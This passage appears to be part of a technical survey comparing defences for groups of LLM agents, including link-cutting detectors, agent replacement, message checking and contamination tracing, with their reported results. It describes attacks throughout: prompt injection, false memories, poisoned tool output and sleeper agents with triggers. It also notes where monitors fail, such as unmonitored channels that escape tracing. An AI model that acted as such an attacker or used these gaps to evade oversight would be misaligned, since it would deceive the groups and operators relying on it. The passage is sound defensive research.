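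A detector can also remove several agents at once. *TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores agents and links for risk, prunes the riskiest links and isolates whole "compromised communities". It reduced toxic output by 58% in groups running on GPT-4o, with a task success rate above 90%. But isolating a community also cuts off its benign members, and may leave them in a small fragment with the attackers.

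### Attack success in different networks

Miao and colleagues compared both detectors on chains, trees, stars and random networks. The table shows attack success rates after three rounds for groups of agents running on GPT-4o-mini. In the prompt injection tests, the attackers were instructed to argue for a wrong answer to questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. In the memory tests, the attackers' memory contained false information.

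| Network | Prompt injection, no defence | Prompt injection, G-Safeguard | Prompt injection, BlindGuard | False memory, no defence | False memory, G-Safeguard | False memory, BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 42% | 19% | 24% | 22% | 4% | 10% |
| Tree | 33% | 19% | 24% | 18% | 3% | 7% |
| Star | 50% | 19% | 22% | 26% | 2% | 10% |
| Random | 42% | 19% | 30% | 25% | 7% | 7% |

Without a defence, attacks spread furthest in the star network, where the central agent passes on what any outer agent tells it. With either detector, the star did about as well as the other networks. G-Safeguard usually did better than BlindGuard, but in these tests it had trained on labelled attacks.

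These rates don't show whether benign agents could still communicate. Wang and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly. A defence can keep this share low by blocking only the attackers or by blocking all communication, because agents that receive no messages keep their original answers.

Wang and colleagues also measured the rate before the agents exchanged any messages, and their results illustrate the problem. For GPT-4o-mini agents connected in a star, the initial rate was 29.1%. After three rounds, it was 48.8% without a defence and 29.1% with G-Safeguard. G-Safeguard prevented the increase, but cutting every link at the start would probably have done the same.

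The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are more encouraging. In groups running on Llama-3.1-70B with G-Safeguard, the share of wrong or malicious agents fell over three rounds from 10.5% to 3.6% in random networks and from 11.0% to 4.3% in star networks. The benign agents may have corrected one another over the remaining links, or they may have corrected themselves on a second attempt. It is hard to separate these explanations without a test of agents working alone for three rounds.

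In one set of tests, Wang and colleagues attacked groups of agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku by hiding instructions in the text that a tool returned. After three rounds, the attack success rate was higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four kinds of network. In star networks, for example, it was 25% instead of 17%. One possible reason is that the detector cut off benign agents whose messages would have helped the others resist. Wang and colleagues report how accurately G-Safeguard recognised attackers in some other tests, often around 80% or better, but they do not separate missed attackers from false flags.

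### How often benign agents lose their links

Even a low error rate produces many wrong cuts when a detector judges every agent in every round. Suppose it wrongly flags each benign agent with a probability of 3% per round. In a group of eight benign agents, the detector makes 24 judgements over three rounds. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong cut is

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%.

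To bring this chance below 5%, the error rate per judgement would have to be about 0.2%.

The errors may well not be independent. An agent with an unusual style is likely to keep it, so a detector that flags the agent once may flag it every time. In the extreme case, where the detector always repeats its first judgement of each agent, the chance of at least one wrong cut falls to 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%. But a wrongly flagged agent then loses its outgoing links for the rest of the conversation instead of for one round.

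Cutting off a benign agent by mistake can also separate other benign agents from each other, depending on the network. In the table below, all eight agents are benign, links run both ways, and the detector cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags. The figures are the chance that at least two unflagged agents can no longer reach each other.

| Network of eight | 3% error rate, in one round | 3% error rate, at least once in three rounds | Three random flags, in one round |
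|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 17% | 42% | 93% |
| Star | 3% | 9% | 38% |
| Ring | 2% | 5% | 86% |
| Fully linked | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As with single removals, random mistakes do less damage in the star than in the chain, and the ring is fairly safe at a 3% error rate. But with three flags in every round, the ring splits unless the three flagged agents are next to each other.

The last column applies to BlindGuard's fixed budget when there are no attackers. BlindGuard must flag three agents, so it makes mistakes whenever a group contains fewer than three attackers, however well it ranks the agents. If there is one attacker, it flags at least two benign agents. If there are none, it flags three, which stops more than a third of a benign group of eight from sending messages each round. Real errors are not random, so the percentages will differ.

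Reducing the flag budget can also let more attacks succeed. Miao and colleagues ran BlindGuard with two flags against three attackers, so at least one attacker always kept its links. On questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the attack success rate rose from 19% to 27% in chains and from 20% to 27% in stars. In trees the difference was only two percentage points.

BlindGuard always flags three agents, so even with exactly three attackers, it wrongly flags a benign agent for every attacker it misses. Its AUC gives a rough idea of how often this happened. Three attackers and five benign agents form 15 pairs of one attacker and one benign agent. In the chains with prompt injection, the AUC was 80%, so on average BlindGuard ranked the benign agent as more suspicious in three of the 15 pairs. One false flag means that between one and seven pairs are ranked wrongly, and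 two mean between four and twelve. If the AUC is an average over groups, BlindGuard therefore wrongly flagged between about 0.4 and 1.7 benign agents per group on average each time. It still nearly halved the attack success rate in these chains.

The number of correct flags also determines whether the remaining agents could be sure of reaching agreement. Without signatures, tolerating f attackers takes at least 3f + 1 agents, so three attackers would require ten agents, and there are only eight. Cutting off three flagged agents leaves five, which can tolerate one attacker but not two, so at least two of the three flags must be correct. The remaining agents also need enough links between them. A chain, tree or star has too few if an attacker remains, because its connectivity is only 1.

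### What happened to benign groups

Miao and colleagues are among the few to have tested a detector on groups without attackers. They measured how accurately groups of GPT-4o-mini agents answered two sets of CommonsenseQA questions, the same sets they had used for prompt injection and for attacks on memory.

| Network | First set, no defence | First set, G-Safeguard | First set, BlindGuard | Second set, no defence | Second set, G-Safeguard | Second set, BlindGuard |
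|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tree | 90.0% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Star | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random | 90.0% | 91.7% | 88.3% | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |

Neither detector did noticeable harm. The percentages fit a test of 60 questions, where each question is worth 1.7 points, so every result is within one answer of the undefended group's. But a test this small could easily miss a loss of a few points, since a score of 54 out of 60 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 80% to 95%.

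The meaning of the result depends on how many agents BlindGuard cut off, which Miao and colleagues do not report. They say they used the same settings as in the attack tests. If that includes the budget, BlindGuard silenced three of the eight benign agents in every round, and the groups still answered as well as before. If they used a threshold instead, BlindGuard may have flagged hardly anyone, and the test would show only that it rarely raises false alarms. The first possibility is somewhat more likely, because their pseudocode always flags a fixed number of agents.

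Miao and colleagues also describe a single case in which wrongly flagging a benign agent helped. Agents in a star network had to say where an aristocratic fox hunter might live. An attacker at the edge sent a wrong answer to the benign centre, and BlindGuard flagged the centre and cut its outgoing links. This stopped the wrong answer from spreading further, but it also cut off contact between all 21 pairs of outer agents, which had no direct links to one another. The loss of contact did no harm because each agent could answer the question alone. The group could not have answered a question that required combining what several agents knew.

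Tests on longer tasks show that the harm from blocking benign agents depends on whether they can recover. *ORBIT* (2026) tested several defences on software-engineering tasks. In 14 of 50 benign tasks, a monitor wrongly blocked at least one action, but the agents tried another approach each time and finished all 50 tasks. Another defence had a quarantined model summarise the output of tools before the main model could use it. This lowered the completion rate on benign tasks from 90.5% to 80.8%. *ORBIT* attributes the drop to details that the summaries left out and the main model could not recover.

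These tests block actions and tool output instead of links between agents, so they are only indirect evidence about detectors. *When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger* (Xiao, Feng and Zhang, 2026) describes a detector that withholds a suspect's message after a first anomaly but still counts its answer. After repeated anomalies, it permanently removes the agent from both the discussion and the final decision, so the group would lose the vote as well as the messages of a benign agent repeatedly flagged by mistake.

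### Spare links or easy questions

Accuracy in the attack-free test may have stayed the same because BlindGuard cut off few agents, because the groups had more links than they needed, or because the questions didn't require any discussion.

Research on reducing computation supports the idea that many links are unnecessary. Every message adds text that a model must process, so several methods remove links that contribute little. AgentPrune, by Guibin Zhang, Yanwei Yue and colleagues (2024), removes such links while the group works, using a table that records whether each link is on or off. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared AgentPrune with their own method, SafeSieve, on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Groups running on DeepSeek-V3 averaged 92.8% with AgentPrune and 94.0% with SafeSieve, while a single agent averaged 89.6%.

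SafeSieve first scores each link between two agents mainly on how well their roles fit together, as judged partly by a language model. As the group completes tasks, the score depends more and more on how often the link contributed to a correct answer. SafeSieve then sorts the agents into clusters and removes low-scoring links. It begins with links between different clusters, but keeps those of each cluster's central agent so that the clusters stay in contact.

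On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a fully linked group of agents solved 95.5%. After SafeSieve removed links, the group solved 95.0%, a difference of less than one problem, and used 27.8% less text. When Zhang and colleagues replaced SafeSieve's clusters with a simpler rule that ranks links one by one, the group solved 93.1%, about four problems fewer than the fully linked group. They warn that such rules, which AgentPrune also uses, can remove critical paths.

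A single agent solved 88.4% of the problems, according to a figure taken from an earlier paper. If that figure is comparable with the group results, working together added about seven percentage points. SafeSieve kept more than nine tenths of that gain, while the simpler rule kept about two thirds. This suggests that groups can lose many links without much harm if the links to cut are chosen carefully.

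A detector, by contrast, removes all of a suspect's outgoing links, including the most useful ones, whether or not another path exists. SafeSieve also started from fully linked groups, which have the most links to spare. In a chain, tree or star, each link is the only connection between the agents on either side of it. If BlindGuard did cut off three agents in these networks without lowering accuracy, the reason can't be that the networks had spare links.

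More likely, the questions needed no discussion. If most agents can answer a question alone, a majority vote will usually be right even if they never communicate. Without a defence, all four networks had the same accuracy on each set of questions, although information travels through them very differently. On the second set, every undefended group was always right, so better communication could not have improved the result. The votes of the flagged agents still counted, which would also have hidden any harm.

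Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that some benchmarks can reveal little about whether a defence harms communication between agents. On MMLU, a single DeepSeek-V3 agent answered 88.0% of questions correctly, and a group with SafeSieve answered 92.4%. If a defence had stopped all communication in that group, its accuracy might have fallen by only about four points, or less if the agents still voted. With GPT-4o-mini on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, the gap between the single agent and the group was 13 points, so a test on those questions would be more likely to detect the harm.

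Both explanations can be true of different groups. A fully linked group probably has more links than it needs, but a star's accuracy on easy questions is little evidence of whether its members can still reach one another. Using both kinds of pruning together could also be risky, because links that are redundant in normal use keep a group connected when a detector wrongly flags an agent. If SafeSieve has already removed most links between two clusters, a detector could then separate them by flagging one cluster's central agent.

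SafeSieve also offers some protection against malicious or low-quality agents. When Zhang and colleagues added such agents to groups, accuracy fell by an average of one to two points with SafeSieve and about five with AgentPrune. But SafeSieve typically needed up to 30 batches of tasks to identify them, so this kind of evidence would come too late for a detector with only three rounds.

### What the experiments leave unmeasured

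None of the experiments on G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and SafeSieve measured how many benign agents could still reach one another after the cuts. Zhang and colleagues say that SafeSieve prevents "information islands", but their evidence is that accuracy on MMLU changed by less than three points. The attack-free test shows that accuracy can stay the same even if the group has split.

Wang and colleagues and Miao and colleagues also did not measure how long agreement took. They stopped their main tests after three rounds and took whatever answers the agents had at that point. Groups in these tests can't time out as they can in the game of Berdoz and colleagues, so a defence that slowed agreement would show up only as lower accuracy, if at all. Miao and colleagues report that three rounds took an average of 0.53 minutes without BlindGuard and 0.56 minutes with it. This shows that the detector itself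 is fast, but not whether the agents need more rounds to agree after it has cut some of them off.

Researchers could measure reachability without running new conversations if they recorded the links and flags in each round. They would remove the flagged agents' outgoing links and count the pairs of benign agents that still have a path between them. Measuring the time to a decision would require new tests, with and without the detector, in which the agents continue until they agree or reach a deadline.

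## Replacing agents, repairing messages and making smaller cuts

Cutting a suspect's links leaves a gap in the network, whether or not the suspect was malicious. Four defences from 2026 try to avoid this. Two replace the suspect with a benign agent, one checks messages before they arrive, and one traces where bad information has gone and blocks only the flows that could do harm.

### Putting a copy in the attacker's place

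Cutting off an attacker does nothing about the benign agents it has already convinced. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent infected if it resisted the attack before the discussion but later gave in. In a preliminary test, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11% higher for attacks on memory and 30% higher for attacks through tools when the defence targeted only attackers than when it also targeted infected agents.

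Their defence, INFA-Guard, takes these steps after each round:

1. A graph neural network gives each agent two probabilities, one of being an attacker and one of being infected. Its inputs include the agent's latest message, the change from the message before it, and the average of all its messages so far.
2. The defence checks whether the flags fit the network. An infection has to come from a neighbour, so an infected agent without a suspicious neighbour is implausible. The defence drops such a flag if the agent is more than two links from any known attacker and its probability of infection is hardly rising. Otherwise it also flags the agent's most suspicious neighbour.
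3. It replaces each flagged attacker with a copy of the benign agent that is least likely to be an attacker, including that agent's model, role, memory and tools. The links stay in place.
4. A language model, GPT-4o in the tests, rewrites the replies of infected agents to remove misleading content.

The table compares INFA-Guard with G-Safeguard, which only cuts outgoing links, in random networks of GPT-4o-mini agents. A group succeeds if most of its agents answer correctly or, for attacks through tools, resist the attack.

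| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, G-Safeguard | Attack success, INFA-Guard | Group success, G-Safeguard | Group success, INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CommonsenseQA | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 81.7% | 85.0% |
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 88.7% | 98.3% |
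| Memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% | 83.3% | 96.7% |

INFA-Guard did at least as well as G-Safeguard in every test, and its own model calls added 7% to 9% to the text the agents processed. It also worked in larger groups without retraining. With 50 agents, the attack success rate after three rounds was 9.2%, compared with 17.3% without a defence.

Wrongly flagging a benign agent does less harm to the network if a copy of another agent takes over its links than if the links are cut. If INFA-Guard wrongly replaces the agent at the centre of a star network, the outer agents can still reach one another through the copy. But the group loses whatever only the replaced agent knew, because the copy has the other agent's role and memory.

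Copies also reduce the diversity that makes a majority vote accurate. INFA-Guard makes every replacement a copy of the same benign agent, and in the round of the replacement each copy repeats that agent's reply. Suppose a group of eight contains three attackers, and each of the five benign agents is right with probability 0.65, independently of the others. If the attackers and any mistaken benign agents all support the same wrong answer, the majority is right 27% of the time. Excluding the attackers from the vote raises this to 76%. Replacing them with three copies of one benign agent raises it to 68%, because that agent's answer then gets four of the eight votes. Later discussion could narrow the gap between replacing the attackers and excluding them, since the copies can then receive different messages.

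Choosing which agent to copy is also risky. If the detector gives an attacker the lowest score, the defence copies that attacker. If a benign agent has a weakness, such as a tendency to believe a certain kind of false claim, its copies will share it.

### Starting a clean replica first

DynaTrust, which Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, designed against *sleeper agents*, instead replaces a suspect with a fresh version of itself. A sleeper agent behaves well until a trigger activates it, so the defence judges agents on their whole history:

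1. A small language model screens every instruction that one agent sends another. It lets clearly harmless ones through.
2. A jury of trusted agents with relevant roles votes on the rest. Each vote counts in proportion to the juror's trust score and its stated confidence.
3. The result updates the sender's trust score, α/(α + β). A safe instruction raises α, and an unsafe one raises β by a much larger amount.
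4. If the score falls below 0.3, DynaTrust starts a replica with the same role and abilities but without the suspect's memory, and connects it to the suspect's neighbours.
5. Once the replica is active, DynaTrust removes all of the suspect's links in both directions.

If each safe instruction adds 1 to α and each unsafe one adds 10 to β, an agent with 20 safe instructions and no unsafe ones has a trust score of 1. One unsafe instruction lowers the score to 20/30, or 0.67, and five lower it to below 0.3. A single mistake doesn't lead to isolation, as with other trust scores that can recover.

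Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on groups of agents that wrote code, with five ordinary programming tasks for every malicious trigger. They compared it with a strict policy that isolates an agent after one failed check. The figures are averages over four agent frameworks and five models.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Benign tasks completed | Benign tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
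| Immediate isolation | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

Immediate isolation lowered the groups' task completion rate by 19 percentage points, while DynaTrust barely lowered it. This is some of the clearest evidence that careless isolation harms benign work. If the wrongly flagged tasks were typical and all failed as a result, they would account for 13 of the 19 points. The other six may come from later tasks that failed because an isolated agent was missing.

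However, the comparison doesn't show how much the replicas helped, because DynaTrust also flagged far fewer benign tasks, and that alone could explain most of the difference. Li and colleagues tested versions without the jury, without the screening model and without the trust history, but none without the replicas.

Waiting longer before cutting off an agent also gives an attacker more time. In a DynaTrust case study of 100 turns that included 20 attacks, the sleeper agent's trust score did not fall below the threshold until turn 69. DynaTrust could still block individual instructions before then, but the agent kept its links. The replica that replaced the agent reached a trust score of about 0.95 within three turns and blocked a new attack at turn 89.

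Replacing a suspect with a replica removes only problems that came from the suspect's memory. If the problem comes from the model or its role instructions, the replica has it too, and the same trigger may activate it. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers who dominate the jury for a subject could protect one another, and that voting adds delay.

A replica that starts without a memory creates another risk in groups that vote. In the group of seven with a quorum of five, replacing a wrongly isolated B5 with a replica would restore the fifth benign vote. But if B5 had already voted and the replica did not know, it could vote for a conflicting proposal, and the quorum rules depend on benign agents never doing that. The group would therefore have to keep B5's voting record even if it discarded the rest of B5's memory.

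### Checking messages before they arrive

SAIGuard checks messages before agents read them instead of waiting for an agent's output. *SAIGuard* describes the removal of flagged agents and their links as the approach of earlier defences. Its own method leaves all links in place:

1. It represents each agent's role, memory, tools and history as a vector, and attaches a vector for the new message to the agent about to receive it.
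2. A graph neural network estimates how the message would affect the other agents over the next rounds, without running their language models.
3. A second network, trained only on benign conversations, tries to reconstruct the estimated state of each agent and of the whole group. It reconstructs familiar states well, so a large error suggests an attack.
4. If an error exceeds a threshold, SAIGuard intervenes. It blocks malicious input from outside the group or replaces it with a benign prompt. If someone has altered a message between two benign agents, it discards the message and asks the sender to write it again.

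SAIGuard intervenes when an error exceeds the median error in benign conversations by more than 3 × 1.4826 times the typical distance from that median. If the median is 0.10 and the typical distance is 0.02, the threshold is about 0.19.

Estimating the effect on the whole group can reveal attacks that look harmless when each agent is checked separately. In a pilot test with six agents, a malicious tool output changed each agent's state by at most 3% but the group's state by 52%.

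In the main tests, groups of eight agents arranged in chains, trees, stars and random networks faced four kinds of attack. The table shows the groups' accuracy with SAIGuard and with two defences that cut links, G-Safeguard and the BlindGuard detector of Miao and colleagues.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 84.6% | 87.3% | 86.0% | 88.0% |
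| Tools | 40.2% | 66.9% | 55.0% | 88.2% |
| Memory | 52.7% | 77.8% | 75.2% | 94.3% |
| Altered messages | 77.7% | 86.1% | 88.1% | 89.0% |
| Average | 63.8% | 79.5% | 76.1% | 89.8% |

*SAIGuard* attributes part of this advantage to keeping agents connected and suggests that isolation disrupts useful collaboration. But SAIGuard also acts earlier than the other two defences and uses a different detector, and either difference could raise accuracy even if keeping agents connected did not help. SAIGuard beat G-Safeguard by 21 points on attacks through tools and 16 points on attacks on memory, where stopping bad input before an agent reads it should help most. It led by less than three points on the other two attacks, although there was also less room for improvement on those.

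The accuracy measure in *SAIGuard* also favours early intervention. A group counts as correct if at least four of its eight agents give the right answer. If three agents are under attack and always answer wrongly, four of the five benign agents have to be right. If SAIGuard stops the attack before it affects their answers, any four of the eight are enough. If each agent is independently right 80% of the time, this alone would raise the group's accuracy from 74% to 99%, even without communication.

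Under prompt injection in the star, G-Safeguard was slightly more accurate than SAIGuard (87.5% vs. 85.8%) and let fewer attacks succeed (7.1% vs. 10.2%). SAIGuard should have had a clear advantage there if keeping links were the main reason. The paper's tests of individual components changed only the detector, so they can't settle the question either.

Rewriting messages also requires trusting whoever rewrites them. SAIGuard asks the sender to rewrite its own message. This relies on the sender being benign, since a malicious sender could disguise the message better. With INFA-Guard, the group has to trust the model that rewrites the replies. A mistake by that model can appear in several agents' messages at once, and an attacker who controls it can write the messages of every agent it corrects.

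### Comparisons that change only the response

Testing whether keeping links helps requires holding the detector constant and changing only how the system responds to a flag. Zhou and colleagues made one such comparison by removing INFA-Guard's copies and rewritten replies and cutting links instead. The attack success rate rose to 12.9% and group success fell to 86.5%, which they attribute to the harm done by cutting links. Averaged over the five tests in the table above, the full system's figures were 10.6% and 90.0%, and G-Safeguard's were 17.4% and 83.1%. If the comparison covers the same tests, the response explains about a third of INFA-Guard's advantage over G-Safeguard in attack success and half of its advantage in group success, and better detection explains the rest.

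Even this difference does not come only from keeping links. The rewriter, GPT-4o, is instructed to give the correct answer and is a stronger model than the GPT-4o-mini agents it corrects, so the group may have done better because a more capable model helped it. Replacing an attacker also turns a wrong vote into a probably correct one, which would improve the result even if the agents exchanged no further messages.

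Zhou and colleagues also tested two versions of AgentXposed, a defence that questions agents to uncover malicious intentions, but they do not discuss how the two compare. One version tries to guide a suspect back to the task, and the other removes it from the group. Over the five tests with GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate averaged 44.8% without a defence, 40.0% with guidance and 40.2% with removal. With the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, it averaged 38.4% with guidance and 40.1% with removal. The choice between them made little difference, but this is weak evidence because AgentXposed stopped few attacks either way.

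INFA-Guard's advantage was also smaller when another team tested it. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with G-Safeguard on five attacks, each in chains and in trees. INFA-Guard had the lower attack success rate in six of the ten cases, G-Safeguard in three, and they tied in one. On mathematics problems in trees, the rate was 26.7% with INFA-Guard and 19.0% with G-Safeguard. Replacing agents is therefore not reliably better than cutting their links, even in networks that a single cut can split.

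Yan and colleagues' own defence, PropGuard, records each agent's state in every round. A trained inspector follows the links from the most suspicious states to find how harmful content spread. PropGuard then corrects the earliest harmful states, for example by removing a false memory, and has the affected agents redo their later replies in order. In chains of agents on CommonsenseQA, attack success fell to 16.0%, compared with 26.7% for G-Safeguard. Fewer individual agents therefore gave wrong answers, but the majority was right 75.0% of the time with both defences.

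Research on single agents offers a cleaner design. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) returned each flagged run to the same point and continued it with different repairs, so everything before the repair was identical. Across 120 runs, the best repair raised the success rate from 52% to 73% without breaking any correct run. Another repair, which sent calculations to a calculator, did no better than a second attempt would by chance. Researchers could test groups in the same way by saving a conversation when a flag is raised and continuing it separately with a cut, a copy, a rewritten message and no intervention. They would also need to include a simple retry for comparison.

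### Tracing where bad data has gone

In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) held the alerts constant and varied the response, though for a different kind of task. Their system, Airlock, protects agents that act on the world, for example by switching lamps or publishing documents. It is mainly meant to stop harmful actions, which the operator marks as protected, while other work continues.

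The agents run under a program that passes on all their messages and actions and records which agent used which data. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock does the following:

1. It traces the output forwards through these records. A task counts as contaminated if it used contaminated data after that data became contaminated.
2. It maps the tasks still in progress, the messages on their way and the actions each agent is allowed to take next.
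3. It contains the contamination with one of two responses. *Full quarantine* pauses every contaminated task and holds its outputs. The *optimised cut* looks for the cheapest set of blocks that leaves no route from a contaminated task to a protected action.

A block in the optimised cut may pause a task, hold one message or withdraw one permission. Each block has a score that estimates how much healthy work it would stop. Suppose pausing an assistant would score 3, because it could no longer answer questions, and withdrawing its permission to control lamps would score 0.5. If either block would stop the harmful lamp commands, Airlock withdraws the permission.

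The calculation is a version of the minimum-cut problem, which is to separate two points in a network by removing links with the smallest total weight. This version is hard in general because one block can stop several flows in different places. In the cases Airlock usually handles, the blocks available at each agent are nested, so pausing a task also stops everything that withdrawing its permission would stop. A standard algorithm can then find the exact answer in well under a millisecond.

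Airlock also counts a block only if it should take effect before the action it is meant to stop, which requires more than 450 milliseconds with the default settings. Since agents keep working during the calculation, Airlock can first impose broader temporary holds. It lifts unneeded holds only after every site has confirmed the necessary blocks and sent its records up to that point. Zhan and colleagues proved that no contaminated protected action can then take place if the alert named the true source and the records are complete.

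### When the smaller cut keeps more work

Zhan and colleagues compared several responses in 54 runs with the same system and alerts. They counted a run as clean if no contaminated protected action took place after the alert. They also measured how much of the healthy work at risk finished without being repeated.

| Response | Clean runs, of 54 | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Block only the faulty agent's direct outputs | 3 | 100% |
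| Cut the faulty agent's future outgoing links | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's whole team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop every task downstream of the fault | 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| Full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Optimised cut | 54 | 100% |

Cutting future outgoing links, which is G-Safeguard's response, left the system clean in only 12 of the 54 runs. It disturbed little healthy work, but it often came too late because other agents had already read the faulty output and were about to act on it. A perfect detector would not have prevented this, because every alert already identified the true source.

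The two Airlock responses differed most in a separate set of ten runs on a single workflow, in which contaminated agents kept taking undeclared actions and starting new tasks. Both responses kept all ten runs clean, but full quarantine retained 54.0% of the at-risk work, while the optimised cut retained 100% in every run. Stopping the faulty agent's whole team also retained 54.0%.

The difference was not significant when contamination spread less aggressively. On static workflows and with moderate spread, the optimised cut kept an average of 4.3 percentage points more work over 48 matched pairs of runs (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 10.6, p = 0.185). It did better in five of the 16 combinations of workflow and alert time, worse in two and about the same in nine. Its largest gain was 51.5 points, and its largest loss was 30.9.

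The rate of spread seems to explain most of the difference. In a small static workflow, contamination follows a few fixed branches. Zhan and colleagues note that each branch usually offered only one or two places to cut, which leaves little to optimise. When contaminated agents keep starting tasks, the contamination reaches parts of the system that also do healthy work. Full quarantine then pauses much more, while the optimised cut can hold individual messages, permissions and new tasks. Zhan and colleagues credit the gain to this finer control as a whole, so calculating the optimal cut exactly may contribute little.

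The 46-point gain may not carry over to other workflows. In 1,860 pairs of simulated runs with spreading contamination, the optimised cut kept 0.76 points less work than full quarantine, although slightly more of its runs were clean. Full quarantine also needed fewer than half as many control messages in the main tests, so it is a reasonable default when faults spread slowly.

A smaller cut can preserve work that full quarantine stops, as a test with language models showed. Agents prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar that contained a false booking, and an assistant answered six questions about the day's schedule. Full quarantine and the optimised cut both prevented every wrong protected action after the alert, with all six combinations of models tested. When the false booking reached the whole group, full quarantine also stopped the assistant, so it answered none of the questions.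 With the optimised cut, it answered five of the six correctly and got only the question about the affected room wrong.

The same test shows a limit of the optimised cut for groups that have to agree: it lets contaminated agents keep talking as long as they cannot take a protected action. In a longer test with a corrupted device schedule, the cut blocked every wrong lamp command after the alert. But when the alert came late, the assistant still gave about 33 contaminated answers per run, while full quarantine allowed none. If the harm is convincing other agents of something false, the cut has to treat the group's decision as a protected action. Even then, it may only stop the decision, not correct it.

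### What tracing requires

Tracing works only if the records are complete. If an agent passes information through an unmonitored channel, it leaves no trace, and Airlock's proof no longer applies. The records also have to arrive quickly. When Zhan and colleagues ran 63 agents, the program that collects the records fell behind, often by more than 30 seconds. Airlock correctly did not report the fault as contained, but only one of 22 runs was clean.

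The main comparison also gave Airlock the true source of each fault. In 36 other runs, the alert reported only a later symptom, and Airlock started from the task where the symptom appeared. The true source was always second on its list of suspects. With the optimised cut, nine of twelve runs were still clean. The other three leaked because the source had also fed branches that the symptom didn't reach.

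Records show which data an agent received, but not whether the data influenced it. In a test with three coding assistants, Airlock marked 11 of 22 messages as contaminated because of three outdated documents. It also counted reading a faulty document to repair it as contamination. A benign agent that had seen a false claim and rejected it would be marked the same way, so full quarantine would isolate the agents best able to correct the mistake.

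Airlock does not repair memories either. In the test with the corrupted schedule, the assistant gave no correct answers after a late alert, whatever the response to the alert, because the schedule was already in its memory. A group would need a method such as PropGuard's or DynaTrust's to make that agent useful in discussion again.

### Rules that block particular flows

Operators can also set rules in advance about which information may influence which actions. *Information-flow control* attaches a label, such as "sensitive", to data. An agent that reads labelled data takes on the label, and so does everything it produces afterwards. A rule can then stop labelled agents from using certain tools. The drawback is *label creep*, in which the label spreads until the rules block a large share of harmless work.

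Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how this depends on the network, without running any language models. They gave five agents tasks of 20 tool calls and measured utility loss as the share of calls that introduced the sensitive label or took place under it. They then subtracted the loss in an ideal network, which has exactly the direct links the task needs, to get the excess loss caused by the network's shape.

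With four sensitive calls per task, the excess loss was about five percentage points in a star, four in a hierarchy, three in a ring and essentially zero in a fully linked group. Sparse networks do worse because agents have to relay data. If A sends sensitive data to C through B, B also takes on the label, and all of B's later calls count as lost, even those unrelated to that data. In a star, the centre soon carries the label and can pass it to every agent it contacts.

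Across nine networks, utility loss decreased as density (the share of possible links that exist) increased, with a near-perfect rank correlation of −0.96. Loss increased with the average distance between agents. Sparse networks therefore do worse under flow rules as well as under cuts, though for a different reason.

Larger groups lost less in total because each agent's separate memory helps contain the label. But the excess loss mostly grew with group size in stars, hierarchies and rings. Fully linked groups avoided this growth but have many more links to monitor, from 10 with five agents to 190 with twenty. A random network in which each link exists with probability 0.3 has on average 70% fewer links than a fully linked group and can perform nearly as well.

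Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the total loss in every network. For example, one agent could handle all the banking, so the others would rarely need to see account data. However, the excess loss in sparse networks rose because total loss fell even more in the ideal network.

These figures overstate the work a real system would lose, because they count every labelled call as lost, whereas a rule might block only some. The simulation also has no way to remove a label from an agent. Gregory and colleagues found that even the ideal network lost some useful work, and conclude that groups also need a safe way to clear labels.
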